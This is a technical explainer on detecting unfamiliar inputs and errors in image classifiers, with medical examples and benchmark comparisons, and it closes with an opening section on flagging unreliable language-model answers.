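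If each class's feature vectors followed a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Longer vectors tended to get higher scores, whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector did not flag them.

This can make the detector fail on inputs that look easy. A plain black image activates few units and gives a short feature vector. On 17 sets of simple synthetic images, the ordinary distance missed more than 10% of the images in 10 sets with SwinV2 and in 14 with a transformer pretrained using CLIP. An organisation might expect any alarm to catch a blank frame from a broken camera, so this case is worth testing.

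Mahalanobis++ normalises every feature vector before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. It missed more than 10% in none of the 17 sets on either network. On NINCO it reduced SwinV2's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar datasets, the average results were:

| Score | Average share of unfamiliar images missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
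| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

In this average, energy no longer has the advantage over softmax that it had in the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10. kNN and Mahalanobis also rank in the opposite order from the one Sun and colleagues found on their ResNet-50. The two studies used different networks and partly different test images, and the network matters. On a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, for example, Müller and Hein found that the ordinary distance missed 95.5% and the normalised distance 44.5%.

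Normalising made results worse on three of the 44 models. Two were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would produce, so there was little to correct. Even the best combination of model and score, Mahalanobis++ on a large transformer called EVA02, missed 17.7% of unfamiliar images.

Normalisation also spread false alarms more evenly. When Müller and Hein set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar images, the ordinary SwinV2 detector's false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 728 after normalisation. In a hospital, uneven false alarms could keep showing reviewers the same few common conditions while errors on others go unflagged.

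### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually of the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The system averages their probabilities to get an answer and can use how much those probabilities differ as a detector score. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which represent a range of plausible weights, and tested it on datasets as large as ImageNet.

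Training pushes every member towards the correct label only on the training images, so the random start may lead them to different answers on unfamiliar images.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2015 to leave it on and run the network many times on the same input. Each run leaves out different units and so gives a slightly different answer.

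### Ambiguity and disagreement

Five models that give an average probability of 50% may all be unsure, or they may be confident of opposite answers. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, can tell these situations apart. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and ranges from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even chance. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its average probability. The average of the members' own entropies measures ambiguity, the uncertainty that each model has by itself. Total uncertainty minus ambiguity is the disagreement. Researchers often call ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement epistemic uncertainty.

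| Probabilities of pneumonia from five models | Average | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

Disagreement between models is a more natural score for novelty than uncertainty they all share. If the five models give different probabilities for an X-ray, the training data probably wasn't enough to determine how to read such an image. All five might give 0.5 simply because the X-ray shows a faint shadow that would be ambiguous even in a patient from a familiar population.

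An alarm meant to catch errors should usually measure ambiguity as well as disagreement. If the models' probabilities are accurate, a model at 0.5 is wrong half the time. But when all five models are at 0.5, a detector based on disagreement alone would give that case the same score as one where all five are certain of the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, total uncertainty depends only on the average probability, so it ranks cases in the same order as the ensemble's softmax confidence. Separating ambiguity from disagreement therefore adds nothing unless the alarm uses disagreement separately.

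### Why models can be wrong together

When all five models give 0.99, we can't work out from their answers alone whether they are right. Suppose each model gets 5% of images wrong on a yes-or-no question. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on about 3 images in 10 million. If they all made the same errors, they would be wrong together on 5% of images and would never disagree.

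Models trained alike are likely to be closer to the second situation than the first. They learn from the same images and labels, including any wrong labels, even if they start from different random weights. The COVID-19 models that relied on shortcuts could do well in training by recognising features that had nothing to do with the disease. All members of an ensemble trained on such data can learn the same shortcut and fail together at a new hospital.

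The proof by Hein and colleagues is another reason for caution. It applies to each ReLU network in an ensemble separately, so almost every member becomes nearly certain of some answer on inputs far enough from the training data. Disagreement is high if the members choose different answers, but total uncertainty falls towards zero if they choose the same one.

Varying the architecture or the training data might reduce shared errors. Monte Carlo dropout offers less variety because every run uses the weights from a single round of training.

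### A comparison from 2020

Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score and compared it with softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images each score missed on their CIFAR-10 network when 95% of familiar images passed. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scenes. One LSUN row uses cropped photographs and the other uses shrunken ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
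|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 15.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.5% | 35.6% | 12.9% |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 68.6% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% | 8.3% | 39.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% | 27.6% | 42.6% |
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 44.2% |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 37.1% |

Mahalanobis distance was by far the best score on textures and house numbers, but energy was better on the four sets of scenes. This may be because textures and house numbers look unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 even in small patches, whereas photographs of places contain skies, grass and roads similar to those in CIFAR-10. The experiment did not test this explanation. Sun and colleagues later found a similar contrast on a different CIFAR-10 network, where Mahalanobis distance missed 9.2% of house numbers and 83.5% of Places365 images.

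The ranking also depends on the measure. Mahalanobis had a higher average AUROC than energy (93.3% versus 91.9%), even though it missed more unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold.

The result changed again when Liu and colleagues trained the network on different familiar data, CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis missed 21.2% of the resized LSUN images, while energy missed 79.5%. On the cropped version, Mahalanobis missed 91.2% and energy missed 35.3%. These are old results on small images, and newer methods have improved on them, but they show how misleading it can be to choose a score based on one test set.

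### Combining scores

Since distance and confidence fail on different cases, an alarm can use both. The simplest rule flags a case if either score passes its threshold. If each threshold flags 5% of familiar cases, the combined rule flags between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how often both scores flag the same case. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers would have to raise the thresholds to offset the extra flags.

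Another option is to merge the scores into one number. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined their label-free distance with ODIN and reported better detection of unfamiliar images. ViM, a score that uses both features and logits, missed an average of 41.9% in the comparison of 44 ImageNet models, about the same as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and more than Mahalanobis++. A weighted combination like the one Lee and colleagues used across layers also needs validation data to set the weights, which raises the same problem as tuning ODIN.

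Correcting the features can also help. Sun and colleagues capped large activations with ReAct before computing the kNN score on their contrastively trained ImageNet network, and the average miss rate fell from 38.5% to 26.5%.

### Flagging unreliable outlines of spinal lesions

Some medical systems use variation between model runs to flag unreliable outputs directly. In segmentation, a model outlines a structure by deciding whether each pixel belongs to it. Researchers have used Monte Carlo dropout in segmenting brain tumours and strokes. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine.

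The team trained five versions of a network on different parts of the data from 160 patients at one hospital. For a new scan, each version ran 30 times with dropout on, which gave 150 predictions for every pixel. The team computed the entropy of each pixel's average prediction, then averaged the entropies over the scan. The score therefore measures total uncertainty, not just disagreement between predictions.

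Duan and colleagues called an outline unreliable if its Dice coefficient was below 0.80. The Dice coefficient is twice the area shared by the model's outline and a radiologist's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 means a perfect match. They chose the alarm threshold using data from the hospital that supplied the training data and tested it on 50 patients from two other hospitals.

The alarm flagged 84.3% of unreliable outlines (its sensitivity) and passed 79.6% of reliable ones (its specificity). Of the flagged outlines, 71.2% were unreliable. These percentages imply that about 19 of the 50 outlines were unreliable, and that the alarm flagged about 16 of them along with six reliable ones. Reviewers would have looked at nearly half the patients. The score was clearly useful, because choosing the same number at random would have caught only about 45% of the unreliable outlines.

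The estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 62.4% to 94.5% for sensitivity and 63.7% to 90.8% for specificity. No whole number of patients out of 50 or fewer gives exactly 84.3%, so the figure may be some kind of average. One radiologist drew all the reference outlines.

The selection of patients matters more for an alarm. Duan and colleagues excluded 90 of the original 300 patients, including 34 whose scans had severe metal artefacts and 18 with very small lesions. A hospital would still receive such scans, and they are the kind on which a model might fail. A small lesion that the model misses entirely could also be hard to flag, because a few uncertain pixels barely change the average uncertainty over a whole scan.

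Still, the study tested the alarm against actual errors, which most comparisons of novelty detectors do not do. The team warns that the threshold applies only to their network and type of scan, so users would have to set it again for another scanner or model.

### What each score needs

The choice of score often depends on what an organisation can get from its supplier.

| Score | Access to the model | Training data | Computing for each case |
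|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Probabilities | None | Almost nothing extra |
| Energy | Logits | None | Almost nothing extra |
| Mahalanobis and its variants | Features | One pass, with class labels for most versions; only means and covariances need storing | One run plus the distances |
| k-nearest neighbours | Features | One pass; stored features of all or some training images | One run plus a search |
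| Deep ensemble | Outputs of every member | Needed to train every member | One run for each member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ability to leave dropout on | None after training | Many runs, often 30 or more |

Setting the threshold requires a sample of familiar cases whichever score the organisation chooses.

The Mahalanobis distance needs less storage than the nearest-neighbor distance. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, it uses 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, about 6 million numbers or 25 megabytes. The nearest-neighbor distance uses stored features of the training images, which take up about 10 gigabytes for all 1.28 million images. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, worked just as well, with an average miss rate of 54.3% compared with 54.7% for the full set. With the Mahalanobis distance, a supplier could also send a hospital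 the means and covariance matrix without handing over a record for each patient in the training data.

The same study measured the time to process one image, including running the network. Softmax and energy took 7.0 milliseconds, kNN took 10.3 with all the training images and 7.0 with 1% of them, and Mahalanobis took 35.8. Mahalanobis can probably be made faster. A direct calculation multiplies by the covariance matrix again for each of the 1,000 classes, but an engineer can transform the features once and then use plain distances.

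At 7 milliseconds a run, an ensemble of five such networks would take 35 milliseconds, and 30 dropout runs would take about 210, if run one after another. The delay hardly matters for an X-ray waiting in a queue, but it could for a camera on a moving vehicle. Duan and colleagues needed 4.2 seconds for 30 runs of one network, so 30 runs of each of the five would take about 21 seconds per patient.

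The larger burden with ensembles is training and maintaining several models. A hospital that already has chest models from two suppliers could compare their answers without access to either model's features. If the suppliers used different training data, their models might share fewer errors than two models from the same supplier, but the hospital would have to check this on its own cases.

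## Testing the alarm on near-familiar inputs and confident errors

An organisation has to run its own test, because results in published comparisons depend too much on the network and the test images to predict how well a score will work on its own cases. The hardest cases are usually inputs that differ only slightly from the training data and wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, so the test needs plenty of both.

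### Building the test

A good test has several groups of cases, all with answers that experts have checked. For the chest model, the groups might look like this:

| Group | How to collect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Hold back cases from the training population | New patients at the training hospitals |
| Similar new classes | Leave a class out of training, or find classes the model never had | A lung disease that is not on the model's list |
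| New sites or sensors | Collect known classes elsewhere | Pneumonia X-rays from another hospital |
| Degraded inputs | Blur, darken or add noise to familiar cases | An underexposed X-ray |
| Plainly different inputs | Collect unrelated images | Knees and blank frames |

A hospital that bought its model cannot retrain it with one class held out, but it can test the detector on diseases that the supplier left out of the training data. In dermatology, the hundreds of rare skin conditions that Guha Roy and Ren describe would be good candidates. The test should include several new classes, because a detector may flag one reliably and miss another. Small samples give rough estimates. If the detector flags 10 of 20 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

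The testers set the threshold once, on familiar cases that they do not use again. For each group, they then measure how well the detector separates the group from familiar inputs and how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. Every answer is wrong in a group of cases from new classes, so the testers have to compare those cases with familiar ones that the model got right.

The two results can be very different. Suppose the model reads 1,000 X-rays from a new machine and gets 900 right. If a detector gives all 1,000 the same very high score, it separates them perfectly from familiar X-rays, but its AUROC for finding the 100 errors among them is 50%, no better than guessing.

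Testers should also report the share of errors flagged, f, for each group of inputs, because the overall f depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a detector flags 50% of the errors on familiar X-rays, 40% of those on X-rays from new machines and 20% of those on new diseases. If these groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of all errors, the overall f is 45%. If an outbreak raises the new-disease share to 50% and the other two shrink in proportion, the overall f falls to 34%, even though the detector is the same.

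Images used to tune the detector must stay out of the final test. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that several well-known studies tuned their detectors on the test images, which makes results look too good. Their benchmark uses one set of unfamiliar classes for tuning and another for testing.

### Near and far results

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on the same data. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, the near images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects. The far images were digits, textures and scenes. When ImageNet was the familiar set, most of the near images came from 980 categories that the classifier had not learned, taken from a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for some of the scores. ASH is a successor to ReAct.

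| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
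| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH beat softmax confidence by more than 10 points on far ImageNet images but by only 2 on near ones. Energy beat softmax by 4 points on far images and was no better on near ones. A hospital that chose a score for its results on far images would expect a large improvement and might see almost none on unfamiliar diseases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detection of near images has improved more slowly partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far images.

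No score was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. The highest ImageNet result on near-familiar inputs, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that shows the network randomly altered copies of its images.

Part of the gap between near and far on ImageNet comes from how Zhang and colleagues sorted the images. In the original *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined near sets as having new classes but a similar style, and far sets as also looking obviously different. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily apply such a rule, so they put the sets on which detectors did worse in the near group. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and they sorted images by content, softmax did slightly better on near images (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%).

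Inputs that a person would consider close to the training data are not always the hardest for a detector. Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*, tested a model that recognises 142 insect species important to farming. They used photographs of human faces and everyday objects as far sets, and other wildlife and unseen insect species as near sets. Energy and Mahalanobis distance did relatively well on the everyday objects and, surprisingly, on the unseen insects. The researchers suggest that the network had learned useful features from similar images during training, but they did not test this.

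Even the best combination of classifier and energy score was far from reliable, with an AUROC of 72%. At the chosen threshold, it flagged about 69% of unfamiliar images and 31% of familiar ones. Across 45 classifiers with accuracies from 80% to 97.5%, higher accuracy did not improve detection with the energy score in the two largest architectures, so a more accurate model does not necessarily come with a better alarm.

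### Pretrained features

Large-scale pretraining can help detect near images because the network learns features that its final task would not have taught it. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers built on vision transformers of the same size. The one that used DINOv2 features detected both near and far images better than the one trained only on ImageNet. CLIP was much better on far images but had no clear advantage on near ones.

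Some of the improvement can come from overlap between the pretraining data and the test images, as with *ICONIC-444*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of 31,807 images from 637 classes that are absent from standard ImageNet (*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). Detection improved sharply in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the test images came from, but their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. A hospital testing a pretrained model should ask the supplier whether the diseases it is using as "new" test cases were in the pretraining data.

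### Errors in the test images

Some images in older test sets are labeled with a new class but also show an object from a class the classifier was trained on. A low detector score is correct for such an image, but the test counts it as a miss.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 supposedly unfamiliar images contain a known class. If a detector misses 20% of the 900 unfamiliar images and passes 95 of the 100 familiar ones, its measured miss rate is 27.5% instead of 20%.

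Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built a cleaner test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. They checked every image by eye to make sure it contained no ImageNet class. They also cleaned existing test sets and found that many detectors worked better than earlier studies had reported. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed even on simple synthetic images. Images that resemble the ImageNet classes remain difficult on the cleaner set too, even for Mahalanobis++.

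Chest X-rays can have the same problem because one patient can have several conditions. If testers hold out a rare disease, they should remove patients who also have pneumonia, or at least report them separately. Otherwise the model may correctly identify the pneumonia, and it is unclear whether the case should count as novel.

Flaws in test images can also make detection too easy. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artefacts, so a detector can succeed without recognising that the scenes are new. Liu and colleagues had used that version when they compared energy with softmax and Mahalanobis distance, which is another reason for caution about their averages.

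### Degraded and restyled images

Most benchmarks compare new classes with clean familiar images. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which the familiar group also included corrupted photographs, drawings and other renderings of known classes, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The corrupted images covered 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. In this test, softmax's AUROC on near images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most of the other detectors also lost more than 10 points, because they often scored altered images of known classes as if they showed new classes.

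Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious fault, since a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But classification accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when they added the altered images, so the classifier got at most 54.4% of those images right. Even if a detector flagged altered images at random, nearly half of its flags would fall on wrong answers. Those flags are mistakes if the detector is meant to find new classes, but useful if it is meant to catch errors, so testers have to score it for both purposes.

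### Why a classifier can overlook a new class

Li and colleagues argue that detectors do poorly on near-familiar inputs because of how classifiers are trained, which is a deeper cause than weak scores or flawed test sets. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to separate its own classes but doesn't reward it for learning features that would reveal a new one.

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label a photograph of a fox "dog" with high confidence. A fox has a long muzzle, like many dogs. Its bushy, white-tipped tail would help distinguish it, but the network may ignore tails if muzzles are enough to separate cats from dogs. Its features for the fox may then match those for a dog. Detectors based on softmax scores, energy or feature distance can all miss the fox in this case, because they all depend on those features.

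If the network also uses the pupils, the fox may fall between the classes and get low confidence. But so might a blurry photograph of a cat, or a picture of a cat and a dog together. Uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose a label, and a familiar image can be harder to label than a new one. Feature distance has a similar weakness, because a familiar dog in an unusual pose can be farther from the training images than a fox in an ordinary pose.

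Li and colleagues showed both problems in experiments. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 53.7%, close to guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

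The same failures appear in larger networks. Many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label, and networks are much less certain about these than about other familiar images. Uncertainty scores separated these multi-label photographs from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also so confident about unfamiliar photographs of striped textures that uncertainty scores barely separated them from ImageNet images.

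To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has this advantage, because nobody can supply examples of every future input. Even so, this "oracle" could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot. Still, no score in common use would have the oracle's advantage of training on the unfamiliar images.

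Mahalanobis distance also did worse than the oracle because it gave weight to features irrelevant to the difference. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average when Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a hospital cannot choose them in advance.

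### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Adding softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance improved texture detection for some models. The combination had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Combining scores helps when they miss different cases, but not when the features of a new class match those of a known class.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a sample of unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10 points. This could be a poor trade for a hospital, because the model might flag more new diseases but make more mistakes on X-rays from a new machine. Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped mainly when the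 training outliers resembled the test images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it raised AUROC on the near test sets from 80.3% to 88.3%, but one of those sets came from the same collection as the outliers.

Another option is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they look like cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class could work for a chest X-ray model that often receives knee X-rays, because staff can collect plenty of those as examples. It is less promising for a disease nobody has seen yet.

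Bayesian methods and ensembles are meant to measure the uncertainty left by limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks with more data, even though new classes still exist. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and as the training set grew, its ability to detect new classes fell towards that of an ordinary classifier. Because the experiment varied only this layer, it does not show that disagreement disappears as fast in a deep ensemble, whose members also learn different features.

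Larger models improved detection, but not enough. At the threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass, softmax confidence missed 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even with the DINOv2 model, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect.

Li and colleagues also tried generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. A better model of the training data can be a worse detector, even though this probability seems to measure familiarity directly. They give a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, ranks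 larger values as more unusual and has an AUROC of about 92.1%. It scores higher because the unfamiliar values happen to lie above the familiar ones, which nobody would know in advance.

### Finding errors instead of novelty

A reviewer needs to see the model's errors, whether or not the inputs are new. This partly answers the objection. Li and colleagues count a high uncertainty score on a photograph of both a cat and a dog as a mistake because the photograph is familiar. But an alarm for errors may be right to flag it, since the model could easily choose the wrong label. The fox that the model confidently calls a dog is still a problem, whether the alarm is meant to catch new inputs or errors, because the answer is wrong and no flag appears.

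Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, directly tested how well scores identify errors. They ranked cases from most to least confident, accepted the model's answers down to a cut-off, and calculated the error rate among the accepted answers. They averaged this rate over every possible cut-off to get the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

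For example, suppose five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates after accepting one, two, three, four and five of them are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC, which is their average, is 19.7%. If both wrong answers came last, it would be 13%. Improving the classifier also lowers the AURC, because it leaves fewer errors to find.

The table gives results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. CAMELYON contains images of lymph-node tissue that may show cancer, and iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

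| Test | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, familiar hospitals | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 6.3% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 8.6% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 7.1% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| iWildCam, new species | 26.7% | 27.1% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, degraded images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
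| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers, held-out digits | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The AURC values for new classes are high partly because the average includes cut-offs so lenient that some new images have to pass. If half the images belong to new classes, even a perfect score has an AURC of about 15%.

The Mahalanobis column tests a distance score that uses features from a pretrained transformer. Stanislav Fort and colleagues proposed this combination in 2021, and Jaeger and colleagues describe it as the state of the art at the time for detecting new classes. It beat softmax confidence on the held-out digits and the CIFAR-10 images, but lost on the new wildlife species and on every test where the classes were familiar. Across all their tests, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that consistently did better than softmax confidence. Scores designed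 to detect novelty did better mainly on new classes that were plainly different.

At the new hospital, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of score. With softmax, the AURC was 14.3% for a convolutional network and 6.3% for the transformer, while the three scores in the table differed by about 3 points. Monte Carlo dropout raised the transformer's AURC to 30.4%, but that increase may reflect changes in the classifier as much as the quality of the score, because dropout can also change the classifier's answers. The convolutional network's results on this dataset varied so much that the team averaged ten runs.

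Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether disagreement between dropout runs works better on new classes and ambiguity works better on familiar ones, as theory suggests. They found no such pattern. On new wildlife species, for instance, the convolutional network had an AURC (lower is better) of 21.8% with disagreement and 17.5% with ambiguity.

These results support starting with softmax confidence when the aim is to catch errors, but newer scores might do better. The study came before Mahalanobis++ and did not include nearest neighbours. The AURC also averages over cut-offs that no hospital would use. An organisation that can review one case in ten should compare the errors each score catches when it flags that share of cases.

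Rounding can make a softmax-based alarm less accurate. A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, and the alarm can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC for finding errors was 94.9% when Jaeger and colleagues calculated the softmax with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. The score may likewise be much less useful to a hospital that receives only rounded probabilities from its supplier.

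### Wrong labels in the training data

Benchmarks mostly use carefully labelled training data, but real labels contain mistakes and, in medicine, honest disagreements. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained 396 classifiers on clean and faulty labels and tested 20 detectors on each. When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell by more than 5 points.

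Wrong training labels hurt some distance scores less than they hurt softmax. In Clothing1M, a collection of photographs from shopping websites, 38% of the original labels were wrong. Softmax's best AUROC was 77.6% after training on corrected labels and 66.0% after training on the original ones. A version of Mahalanobis distance that uses several layers of the network stayed at about 95%. But most of the unfamiliar images in this study looked very different from the training data, and the method often did worse than guessing on two of the three types of network. Zhang and colleagues found that its AUROC was 49.7% on unfamiliar images similar to those in ImageNet.

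Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained each network on half the classes in a set of bird species or aircraft models and used the rest as new classes. A similar problem arises when an aircraft-recognition system is given an image of a variant that is not in its catalogue. Detection got worse both when the new classes were more like the known ones and when more training labels were wrong.

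For a review alarm, the most useful finding by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is that most detectors poorly separate familiar images the classifier got wrong from unfamiliar images. Softmax confidence separated the two groups with a median AUROC of about 50%, and only four of the 20 detectors reached 60%. The researchers treat this as a serious limitation. It is one for a system that must know why a case is unusual, for example to send new diseases to a specialist, but it can be an advantage for an alarm that sends every doubtful case to the same reviewer, since both groups need review. The four detectors that separated the groups best did so by scoring the misclassified familiar images as relatively normal, so they may let more of those mistakes pass.

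An organisation can estimate how sensitive its detector is to labelling mistakes by changing some training labels at random and retraining. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that random changes usually hurt detection more than the same number of real mistakes, so this gives a pessimistic estimate.

### The ceiling set by confident errors

Every error that scores below the threshold passes without a flag. If a share s of all errors scores as safe, the detector can flag at most the rest:

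f = 1 − s

When 40% of errors score as safe, f, the share of errors flagged, is 60%. If the model alone decides the unflagged cases, the catch rate cannot exceed 60%.

The ceiling can be much lower for particular groups. No image in ImageNet-OOD has a correct label on the classifier's list, so every answer is an error. Softmax on the ResNet-50 missed 77.4% of these images, so its ceiling for that group is 22.6% at that threshold. Li and colleagues report that the largest DINOv2 model, with the largest logit as the score, missed 44.8%, which gives a ceiling of 55.2%.

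Flagging more cases raises the maximum share of errors that reviewers can catch, but how many correct answers are flagged too depends on how far the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. The network that mistook dogs for trucks gave those dogs and real trucks nearly the same confidence scores. To flag 60% of the dogs, an alarm based on confidence would have to flag roughly 60% of the real trucks as well.

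A second score can help if it measures something different from the first. If a softmax score misses 40% of errors and a distance score flags a quarter of those, the two together flag 70%. They will flag fewer if the confident errors also have familiar features, as the dogs did in the network that confused them with cats. Testers should therefore count how many of the errors missed by one score are flagged by the other, instead of adding up the scores' separate results.

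To measure s, experts have to check unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. If they find 50 errors and 20 of them scored as safe, the estimate of s is 40%, but the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 54%.

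## Flagging the answers of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a softmax probability, much as an image classifier does for its classes. But a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and it is much harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to it.

### What "unfamiliar" means here

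A hospital knows roughly which X-rays its chest model was trained on, but outsiders can seldom check whether a question resembles anything in the training data of a general-purpose language model, which includes much of the web. Most questions do resemble something in that data. For example, a question about a rare drug resembles thousands of questions about common drugs, even if the fact needed to answer it never appeared.

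A language model can give a wrong answer even when the question is similar to its training data. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a model can be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. Most methods therefore look for signs that an answer may be wrong, whether or not the question is new.

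| Signal | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Token probabilities |
| Embedding distance | How far a text lies from a reference set of texts | Embeddings and a reference set |
| Disagreement between samples | Whether repeated answers to one question differ in meaning | Several answers |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | One extra request |
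| Probe | Whether internal activations resemble those that went with wrong answers | Activations and a set of marked answers |

Only embedding distance measures novelty, and it does so relative to the reference set. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, much as features represent an image. An organisation could use the questions it has already tested the model on as its reference set. A flag would then mean that a question is unlike any the organisation has tested, which is a sensible reason for review even if the model saw many similar questions in training.

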